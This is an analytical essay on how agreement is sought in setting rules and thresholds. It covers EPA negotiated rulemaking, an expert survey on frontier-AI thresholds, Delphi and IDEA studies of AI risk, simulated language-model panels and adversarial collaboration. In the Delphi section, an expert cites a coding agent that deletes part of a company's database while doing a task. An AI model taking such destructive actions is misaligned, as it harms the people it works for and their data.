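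Congress had repeatedly heard that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it, and his own counts were much lower.

| EPA rules | Number of rules | Challenges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1987–1991 | 1,568 | 411 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major laws, 1980–1991 | 220 | 77 | 35% |
| Negotiated | 12 | 6 | 50% |

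These figures cover only twelve rules and don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. The figures are harder to reconcile with the 20% rate that a government review had claimed for negotiated rules, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

Coglianese's explanation, quoted in Government Executive's *Study* (1998), was that negotiation "adds new sources of conflict and raises unrealistic expectations" about what participants can gain. Some of the disputes he described arose from the agreements themselves. For example, oil companies accused the EPA of breaking the deal on cleaner petrol by including later limits on nitrogen oxides, while the agency said the committee had never discussed them.

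Other disputes came from groups outside the negotiations. Furniture makers and environmental groups agreed on a list of chemicals "of potential concern" that manufacturers might use as substitutes in wood coatings. Three chemical trade associations that had not taken part went to court over the list.

### Harter's reply

Harter called Coglianese's findings on time "meaningless". FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* introduced him as the Act's principal architect, so he had a reputation at stake, but some of his objections were reasonable. He argued that counting from an agency's first published notice made negotiation look slow, because some agencies had begun a rule in the ordinary way and turned to negotiation later. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced it would negotiate.

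Harter had a stronger case about a rule on leaks from chemical plants. After the committee had finished, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and the EPA made the agreement part of a much larger rule, which took years. Coglianese accepted that this had caused a delay but replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

Harter and Coglianese also disagreed about which lawsuits to count. In 1996 Harter told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency had issued "intact". This excludes cases in which the agency changed the agreed text or added to it. It is a fair test of whether negotiators keep their word, but an agency that hopes to stay out of court needs to know about all the challenges. Coglianese also pointed to challenges that count even under Harter's narrower test, in which outsiders sued over rules that the negotiators found acceptable.

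However, counting petitions can exaggerate conflict. Only two of the six challenges reached a judicial decision, and a group may file just to meet a deadline while it keeps talking to the agency. Petition counts can exaggerate conflict over ordinary rules in the same way, so this does little to support the claim that negotiation reduces litigation.

Harter later argued that negotiation produces better rules. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this.

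### What participants thought of it

Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed 101 people from eight negotiations for *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, and 78% said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. Only six of the 101 came from the one negotiation in the sample that had failed. The researchers then interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary rulemakings. In early results, 85% of the negotiators and 76% of the others thought the benefits at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to value taking part in rulemaking whether or not they negotiate the rule.

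Environmental groups were less satisfied than other participants, perhaps partly because of the expense. Doniger said that the cost to the NRDC was enormous and that it would not join many more negotiations without reimbursement. But he didn't want the industry to pay, because other environmental groups could then say that the industry had bought the NRDC's agreement. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that negotiated rules seemed more responsive to participants than ordinary rules, but that their outcomes might also be more unequal.

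### When bargaining produces a number

The stove makers kept negotiating because the EPA had to issue a standard whether or not they agreed, and the states could act as well. Doniger doubted that many industries would negotiate without such special circumstances. If an agency will act only when everyone agrees, a company that prefers no rule can block one by refusing to agree. The deadline had to be somewhat flexible, though, because the committee had planned five meetings and needed a sixth to finish.

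The EPA used similar pressure in a dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon, although it did not follow the Act's procedure. In 1991 it proposed that a coal-fired power plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. The owners faced costs of about $2 billion, while environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. Neither side liked the proposal, so both had a reason to look for something better. Within two months they agreed on 90% averaged over a year, which gave the environmentalists their percentage and let the owners offset days of high emissions with days of low emissions. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity then sued but lost.

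Talks are also easier when the parties are few and known in advance. Doniger persuaded the EPA not to negotiate the choice of sites for radioactive waste, because nobody could tell in advance who would be on which side. With a unanimity rule, each extra member can block the result, but leaving people out creates opponents like the irrigation districts.

Dividing the dispute into parts also helps. In an earlier negotiation, Doniger and the makers of truck engines had to set the penalty for selling an engine that failed emission standards. The companies had maximums in mind for the penalty and for the share of the industry that should have to pay it in the second year, while the NRDC had minimums for the fourth. They first agreed on the form of an equation. On the last day, a budget official tried different coefficients until the results fell within everyone's limits.

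Negotiators found no such solution for protecting farmworkers from pesticides. One party walked out, and the EPA took almost seven years to issue a rule. Coglianese concluded from this case that negotiation cannot resolve every dispute over values or scientific evidence.

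## A survey of 166 experts on how AI thresholds should be set

The wood stove committee needed six meetings to find out what each side could accept. Negotiators can learn some of this from a survey before they meet. In autumn 2024 Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI (the AI policy arm of the intergovernmental OECD), surveyed experts on who should set thresholds for advanced AI, what units to use, and what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. They published the results in August 2025.

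Participants answered the survey only once, and they could write down their reasons but did not see anyone else's. The survey therefore found agreement that already existed and involved no deliberation. In a Delphi study, by contrast, the panel sees its own answers and then answers again. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposed that a large AI conference hold both surveys and debates, because surveys show how far researchers already agree, while debates can force the deliberation that less obvious agreement requires.

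### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues invited 268 members of OECD.AI's expert network and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. About 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. These percentages are consistent with a base of the 116 who finished, which would mean about 25 people worked in the private sector.

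Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip a question.

Sectors match factions only roughly. The 54 named responses include some from Google, Microsoft, IBM and the accountancy firm PwC. An accountancy firm might sell the outside checks that a developer would have to submit its models to. Civil society is just as mixed, with participants from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights. The survey can show that companies disagree with everyone else, but not that catastrophic-risk researchers disagree with rights campaigners.

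### Who sets thresholds and who checks them

The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average of 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set came second, at 1.54. Participants also wanted thresholds to be updated regularly (1.47) and enforceable by governments (1.46).

The least popular idea was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42. Participants preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, campaigners and affected people (1.08). They were neutral on having governments set outer limits and letting each company set its own thresholds within them (−0.03).

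The experts gave accredited third parties the highest score (1.28) for checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold, followed by state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). The score for third parties fell to 0.46 when the wording allowed auditors without accreditation. The experts therefore seem to want outside auditors to be accredited, but no statement covered who should accredit them.

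Some of this agreement, as on Polis, is on statements that commit people to little. Hardly anyone could oppose the statement that thresholds should be justified (1.42). The statement on verification commits companies to more, because its full wording says outsiders should get the information they need. But it doesn't specify which information, and a developer might willingly share test results while refusing access to the model itself.

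### An average can hide a group that disagrees

One statement proposed using compute thresholds to identify AI systems that need further scrutiny, for example through evaluations. The private sector averaged −0.167 and everyone else 0.788. With about 22% of participants in the private sector, the pooled average is roughly

0.22 × (−0.167) + 0.78 × 0.788 = 0.58

The published average is 0.68, probably because it includes people who left the survey before giving their sector. Both figures suggest that experts mildly favour the idea, and neither shows that the private sector, which includes the AI companies, leaned slightly against it. If half the participants had worked in that sector, the average would have been 0.31.

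Schuett and colleagues highlighted five statements on which the sectors differed.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to find systems that need more scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.417 | 0.515 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |
| Tell an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
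| Limited evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.667 | 1.455 |

The two groups differ nearly as much on reporting to a public body as they do on compute thresholds, but both give a duty to report some support, while one group is unconvinced by a compute threshold. For someone drafting a standard, this matters more than the size of the gap.

A positive average is weaker evidence of agreement than endorsement across groups. If 18 of 24 people somewhat agree and 6 somewhat disagree, the average is still positive, at 0.5. But under the ISO definition of consensus, those six could be enough to block a standard.

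The private-sector averages also come from very few people. All five in the table are multiples of 1/12, and all five for everyone else are multiples of 1/33. This would be unlikely unless the first group had 12 or 24 members and the second had 33 or 66, so the comparison probably left out many people who had skipped questions. Even with 24 members, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the private sector's average on compute from −0.167 to zero. It is therefore safer to say that the private sector was less keen than the others than to say that it was opposed.

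Comparing two groups on 98 statements should also produce about five differences by chance at the usual confidence level. Chance is unlikely to explain all the differences found, because the gaps are wide. On open models, for example, the plausible gap ranges from 0.4 to 1.45.

### Numbers, tiers and consequences

Agreement weakened when the statements moved from the qualities of thresholds to their values and effects.

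| Topic | Stronger agreement | Weaker or no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Thresholds should account for uncertainty (1.38) | They should be numbers or numerical ranges (0.62) |
| How many | Different risk thresholds for different harms (1.22) | Two tiers of risk threshold (0.02); more than two (0.50) |
| Basis | Threat models should inform capability thresholds (1.05) | Risks people accept in daily life should determine risk thresholds (−0.02) |
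| Consequences | Companies should add safeguards at a capability threshold (1.23) | Risk thresholds should not be part of a strict release rule (0.00) |

Participants wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, but about a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical (first row). This is awkward for anyone who wants a standard, because a threshold in words is hard to verify, as OpenAI found with Astra.

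Participants were just as undecided about how to choose a number. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) had almost equal support, although the three methods could produce very different limits. Participants agreed more strongly that thresholds from other industries might not suit AI (0.82).

Experts discussed that problem in person at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, and an OECD.AI article, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, described the session. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, but AI has few past incidents for estimating such a rate, and general-purpose models have too many uses for one estimate to cover. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The article reports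 no votes, so it doesn't show whether the reply persuaded anyone.

Many of the experts were unsure whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, with 24% neither agreeing nor disagreeing and another 14% answering "I don't know". Deliberation might help more here than on a question where people have already taken sides, because people without a view can form one without giving up another.

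Pausing development was more contentious. Using capability thresholds to decide whether a developer should pause scored 0.50, with the second-largest spread of answers in the survey. Requiring a company to pause if its model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards scored 0.83. Pausing after a model crosses a red line scored 1.27. Fewer people answered the later questions, so the comparison is rough, but the wording of the condition seems to matter a good deal. Many who hesitate to let a capability threshold alone stop development might accept a pause when adequate safeguards cannot be added.

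### The dispute over training compute

Answers varied most on whether any thresholds should use training compute. The average answer was 0.28, with a standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) of 0.97.

These two figures cannot show whether there are opposed camps. If 64 of 100 people somewhat agree and 36 somewhat disagree, the average is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.96. They are the same if 8 strongly agree, 36 somewhat agree, 36 are neutral, 16 somewhat disagree and 4 strongly disagree. A mediator would face a split in the first group and a large undecided middle in the second.

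Bommasani counted three camps in the published literature. Some researchers think compute thresholds are desirable if regulators design them well, some would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues for using compute as an initial filter. The EU AI Act uses compute in roughly this way. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, doing without such a filter would be impractically onerous and would punish startups. The article was a reply to Governor Newsom, who had questioned compute thresholds at about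 the time of the survey.

One of the critics' two complaints is that thresholds cause false alarms. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argued that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. False alarms are a limited problem when a threshold is used as a filter, because a harmless model that exceeds it should pass the evaluations that follow, though its developer still has to pay for them.

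The other complaint is that dangerous models will fall below the threshold and might then go untested. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarised several ways this could happen, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or giving a finished model more computation each time it answers. In Ansari's example, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

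Newer training methods add to the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the computation used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main training stage. At those rates, reasoning training would grow from a tenth of the main stage's computation to the same amount in about four to seven months. Reasoning training has also yielded more ability per operation, so if that continues, a future model could stay well under a threshold and still exceed the abilities the threshold was meant to catch. OpenAI released its first reasoning model at about the time the survey opened, so many participants probably answered without considering reasoning training.

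Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany nevertheless pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. People could therefore agree that the threshold should be revised without agreeing on whether to raise it.

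*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews of the 10^25 threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The same threshold was still in force in September.

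The experts did agree that regulators should not use compute alone to judge whether a system's risk is unacceptable (a score of 1.20). Support rose as the proposed use of compute thresholds became more modest. Having them at all scored 0.28, using them to select models for scrutiny scored 0.68, and assessing risk further once a model exceeds one scored 0.97. Part of the last increase probably comes from the wording, because someone who opposes compute thresholds can still think a company should act if its model exceeds an existing one.

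### Forty-five replies to a public consultation

OECD.AI also ran a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions and 45 participants. The organisers encouraged participants to discuss with each other on the OECD's *AI Futures* page, but this was an online comment section rather than a structured deliberation.

The participants were not a cross-section of the public either. They included Heim and Bengio, as well as Sara Hooker, who had written a leading critique of compute thresholds. Francesca Rossi, another participant, co-chaired the OECD expert group that launched the consultation. At least three people took part in both the consultation and the survey, so the consultation is not fully independent evidence.

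Two analysts sorted the comments by theme and resolved their differences. In the comments, 25 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, while 19 valued it as a way to assess systems before development and release. Only 3 thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, 4 strongly opposed them, and another 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold. Evidently, people can weigh the same strengths and weaknesses differently and still agree on a modest role for compute.

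Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where companies deploy a system or how many people it reaches. A similar statement in the survey scored 0.94, far above the 0.28 for compute. Such a threshold could cover software that rejects tenants, which may need little computation to train, so it suits rights campaigners better than one designed to find the most powerful models.

### Missing answers and leading questions

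Up to 161 people rated statements in the first group, on the qualities of thresholds, but only 112 to 114 rated those in the last group. If people who doubted the idea of thresholds were more likely to drop out, the later averages, including those on consequences, overstate support. The sample was also not random, because most invitations went to a network that already advises the OECD.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Some participants expressed doubts about this in written comments, and four objected that the fixed answers did not suit people who rejected the survey's assumptions. Surveys of this kind also tend to overstate agreement because some people agree with most statements put to them.

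To protect anonymity, the researchers did not release the written comments or the demographic data. Outsiders therefore cannot group the answers by faction or check whether the people who wanted outside verification also wanted a model's release to depend on the result.

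## A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts how much harm they expected AI to cause by 2030. A Delphi study puts the same questions to a panel several times and, between rounds, shows the members what the others said. The 166 experts in the thresholds survey, by contrast, answered once, without seeing one another's reasons. The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and doctors now use it to write clinical guidelines.

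### How a Delphi study works

The organiser sends each expert the questions and some background. Everyone answers alone, usually with a number and a written reason. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers, the main arguments and the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then answer again, repeating this until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Three rounds typically take three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

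Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor without either knowing who the other is. Repeated rounds let participants notice and correct disagreements that arise only because they read a definition differently, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

The organiser also needs a rule for what counts as consensus. Many studies require 70 or 80% agreement, but Speed and Metwally (2025) call these cut-offs arbitrary in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*. If 76 of 100 experts agree with a proposal, it passes a 70% rule and fails an 80% rule. Neither rule depends on whether the other 24 all belong to the same faction.

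### Twenty-four risks under two scenarios

Saeri and colleagues ran the study's three rounds in September, October and November 2025, with experts from 37 countries. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They included risk managers at large companies and staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

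For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that level a 20% chance. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm meant up to a million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but harder to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

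The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
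| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's (misalignment) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel estimated that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. These figures can't be added together because some of the risks overlap. For example, dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or design weapons, overlap with weapons and cyberattacks. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

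Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore suggests that the panel thought precautions would help, but a regulator can't use it to decide which precautions to require.

### How much depends on the 10% line

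Saeri and colleagues caution that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They first set the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The lower minimum would presumably have put more risks above 10%. Even $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a very bad year for cybercrime could count as the same level of harm as a million deaths.

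Some of the 18 risks are also close to the line. False information averaged 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

Despite this caution, the paper argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, citing American guidelines on dam safety. The argument works only if "catastrophe" means something similar for AI as for dams and the experts' estimates are roughly right. The panel members were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do. If the panel overestimated every risk by a factor of two, only the top two of the five risks in the table would stay above 10%, both narrowly.

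### Agreement on who should act

The panel agreed more clearly on who is responsible for reducing the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public and others affected by AI had similarly high scores for vulnerability but mostly 2 or 3 for responsibility.

This supports a standard that puts most duties on developers. However, only nine of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, so the agreement is mainly among outsiders about what those companies should do.

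For these ratings, consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median, the middle answer. It also required more than 60% of answers to equal the median according to the paper's methods section, but more than 50% according to its supplement. If 55 of 100 experts answered 4 and the rest answered 3 or 5, they would have a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the methods section's.

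When the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" (5), 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). The consensus rule may explain part of this gap. A median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, which almost guarantees that the rating meets the rule's minimum share, while a median of 3 is possible with only 30% choosing 3. But the rule's 90% test is harder to meet at a median of 5, where it allows only two different answers, than at a median of 3, where it allows three. The experts therefore probably did agree more about the extreme cases.

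Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to the severity estimates, because each expert gave a spread of probabilities rather than a single answer. The 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities is an average, and the researchers do not claim that the experts agreed on it.

### Where three rounds left disagreement

The paper gives no overall figure for how far answers moved between rounds, although its data are public. In the written comments, one expert raised the vulnerability of education to groups of interacting AI agents from "minimal" to "high" after reading the other comments, while another read the comments on unreliable AI and kept the same ratings. The questionnaire filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

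On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their estimates differed especially widely for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI welfare. These risks have no historical record on which to base an estimate, whereas estimates for cybercrime can start from past losses.

Some of the dispute over misalignment was about what it means for AI to have goals. One expert commented that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm comes from human values built into the model. Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task. On this view, the agent was pursuing a goal that conflicted with its user's, whether or not it had anything like human intentions. A third put less weight on the extremes, expecting many narrow agents to cause smaller accidents rather than one superintelligent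 system that was either safe or catastrophic.

The experts did not all interpret the AI welfare risk in the same way. Some considered whether AI could suffer, while others considered the harm to people from bad decisions based on a mistaken belief that it can. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts. Repeated rounds are supposed to clear up this kind of misunderstanding, but they did not do so in this case.

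Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements. That seems right, because another round with the same evidence would mostly repeat the same arguments. They also distinguish disagreements that evidence could settle from those it could not. Better data could show which industries are most exposed to AI failures, but whether a cloud provider is responsible for what its customers' AI agents do depends on how much blame an indirect contributor deserves. For the remaining disagreements, they suggest methods such as adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds.

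### What the average leaves out

The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range of opinion. About 120 people claimed expertise in the subject. If all of them answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is larger than the average.

If three quarters of the experts had put the risk at 6% and one quarter at 68%, the average and spread would have been the same. A single group with a long tail of very worried people could also have produced them. If there were two such camps, a standard that banned risks above 10% would rule out something that three quarters of the panel considered to be below that limit.

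Dropout is a smaller problem. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, while Speed and Metwally mention Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants. If everyone who left would have put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 5%, including them would lower the average from 21.5% to about 18%.

The choice of panel probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the people they invited, and only 163 of them took part. Other panellists nominated themselves through a public form. People worried about AI may be more willing to spend three rounds discussing its risks, and specialists in one risk may be especially worried about it.

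In one question, all the experts, whatever their speciality, could choose up to three main concerns from the full list of risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts included it.

### A Delphi study designed to find conflict

A Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method from around 1970, aims to map the arguments on a policy question rather than bring a panel to agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on AI regulation, conducted in 2024 with 29 European experts. Twenty-two took part in the first round and 19 in the second, but only 12 took part in both. The researchers let new members join and did not give participants detailed results from the first round, so the study can't show whether hearing other views changed anyone's mind.

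86% of the experts thought it desirable to have strong global institutions governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. In the second round, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only one of the 19 respondents in that round worked in industry, so the result is weak evidence of whether companies would accept an alternative.

Ojanen and colleagues found more consensus than they had expected, but they defined it loosely. They counted a question as high consensus if two neighbouring answers together made up at least 80% of responses. When asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years, 41% of experts answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. The combined 82% counted as high consensus, although half of those experts had not taken a side.

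The written comments showed that experts with similar numerical estimates of AI risk had different risks in mind. Some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of long-term threats to human survival. Two such experts could give a proposed standard the same score but want it to cover different models.

### Estimates that need no consensus

Some Delphi variants keep the rounds but drop consensus as a goal. One is the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses it to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the steps:

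1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates as a group.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study. Participants don't have to bring their views closer together.

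In a typical question, experts read a description of a task and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve. They then estimate the chance that a criminal group using this model could develop a certain type of malware. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. For example, an expert might say 30%, with a range from 20% to 50% and 80% confidence. Letting experts state their own confidence is supposed to reduce the common tendency to make ranges too narrow.

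Collecting detailed estimates from experts takes a lot of work. SaferAI recruited nine cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One of its models, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required each expert to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each expert therefore had to provide 50 estimates, made up of 200 numbers, along with reasons. A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

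To combine the answers, the researchers turn each one into a probability curve. In the example above, the curve would peak near 30% and have 80% of its area between 20% and 50%. A computer then picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. It calculates the annual damage from those values and repeats the process many times. The results form a single distribution that includes every expert's views.

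Suppose there are two experts, whose best guesses are as follows, and ignore their uncertainty for simplicity.

| | Attacks attempted per year | Chance of success | Damage per successful attack | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100 | 5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expert B | 400 | 40% | $1 million | $160 million |

Half the draws give $5 million and half give $160 million. Averaging the two experts' inputs first, to 250 attempts and a 22.5% chance of success, would give about $56 million, a figure neither expert believes. If a regulator had set a limit of $100 million, the model would appear safe based on that average, even though the combined distribution would show a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

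Taking all the values from one expert at a time also prevents the computer from combining A's number of attempts with B's chance of success, which would describe a future neither expects. Unlike an average, the method keeps the disagreement visible in the final result. But it treats all experts as equally reliable, so with nine experts, one extreme view accounts for a ninth of the results.

### Persuasion or conformity

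Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform, because a chart of the panel's answers still shows people how unusual their own are. Speed and Metwally warn that seeking consensus can push answers toward an average or a vague general statement, leaving out the conditions experts would attach.

Lorenz and Fritz report that in SaferAI's ransomware study, one measure of the spread of human estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts moved toward the panel's average but generally did not give it as a reason. They may have been persuaded by better arguments or uncomfortable about standing out, and it is not possible to tell which from the figures.

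Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether experts accept whatever numbers they see. They asked a cybersecurity specialist to review 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons supporting them. The specialist objected to all three. This result is mildly reassuring, but the test involved one person and estimates of attacks without AI, for which historical evidence exists. A false figure about such attacks is probably easier to reject than one about AI models that nobody has built yet.

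### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the human panel. They gave one model five expert personas, such as different kinds of security specialist, and used another copy as the mediator. The personas made estimates, read an anonymous summary and revised their answers, as human panelists would.

The researchers first tried questions with known answers. The simulated experts had to predict how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other results. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks.

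For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. The estimates of the two human panels in SaferAI's earlier malware study differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of these human panels by 5.0 points, and the Opus panel differed from the same one by 12.8. A simulated panel could therefore be closer to a human panel than another human panel was. This is encouraging for the use of simulated panels, but it also means that the choice of human experts can change an estimate substantially.

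The simulated panels did worse on quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. They also misread a question about ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Most simulated experts started by multiplying the two to get $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. Clearer wording largely fixed the problem, and rerunning the panel was cheap, which it would not have been with people.

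Agreement among the personas means very little. On the ransomware questions, personas using the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round but only 0.5 after reading the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, rather than from the final agreement.

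Simulated panels might help fill in the hundreds of estimates that a detailed risk model needs, especially if people check the most important ones. They are less useful for finding agreement between factions, because a persona that accepts a threshold does not commit any company or campaigner to it.

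## Rival camps on AI risk working together

In adversarial collaboration, opponents try to work out together what would change their minds. Saeri and colleagues suggested it for the disputes their Delphi study left unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, had already tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023. FRI's participants met their opponents one to one, unlike members of a Delphi panel.

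### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI had run a larger tournament in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at short-term prediction, discussed threats to humanity for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI.

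For the second attempt, FRI recruited 22 people whose views on AI risk were far apart. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected their forecasts of an existential catastrophe to be above 10%. Because FRI chose the groups for their opposing views, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

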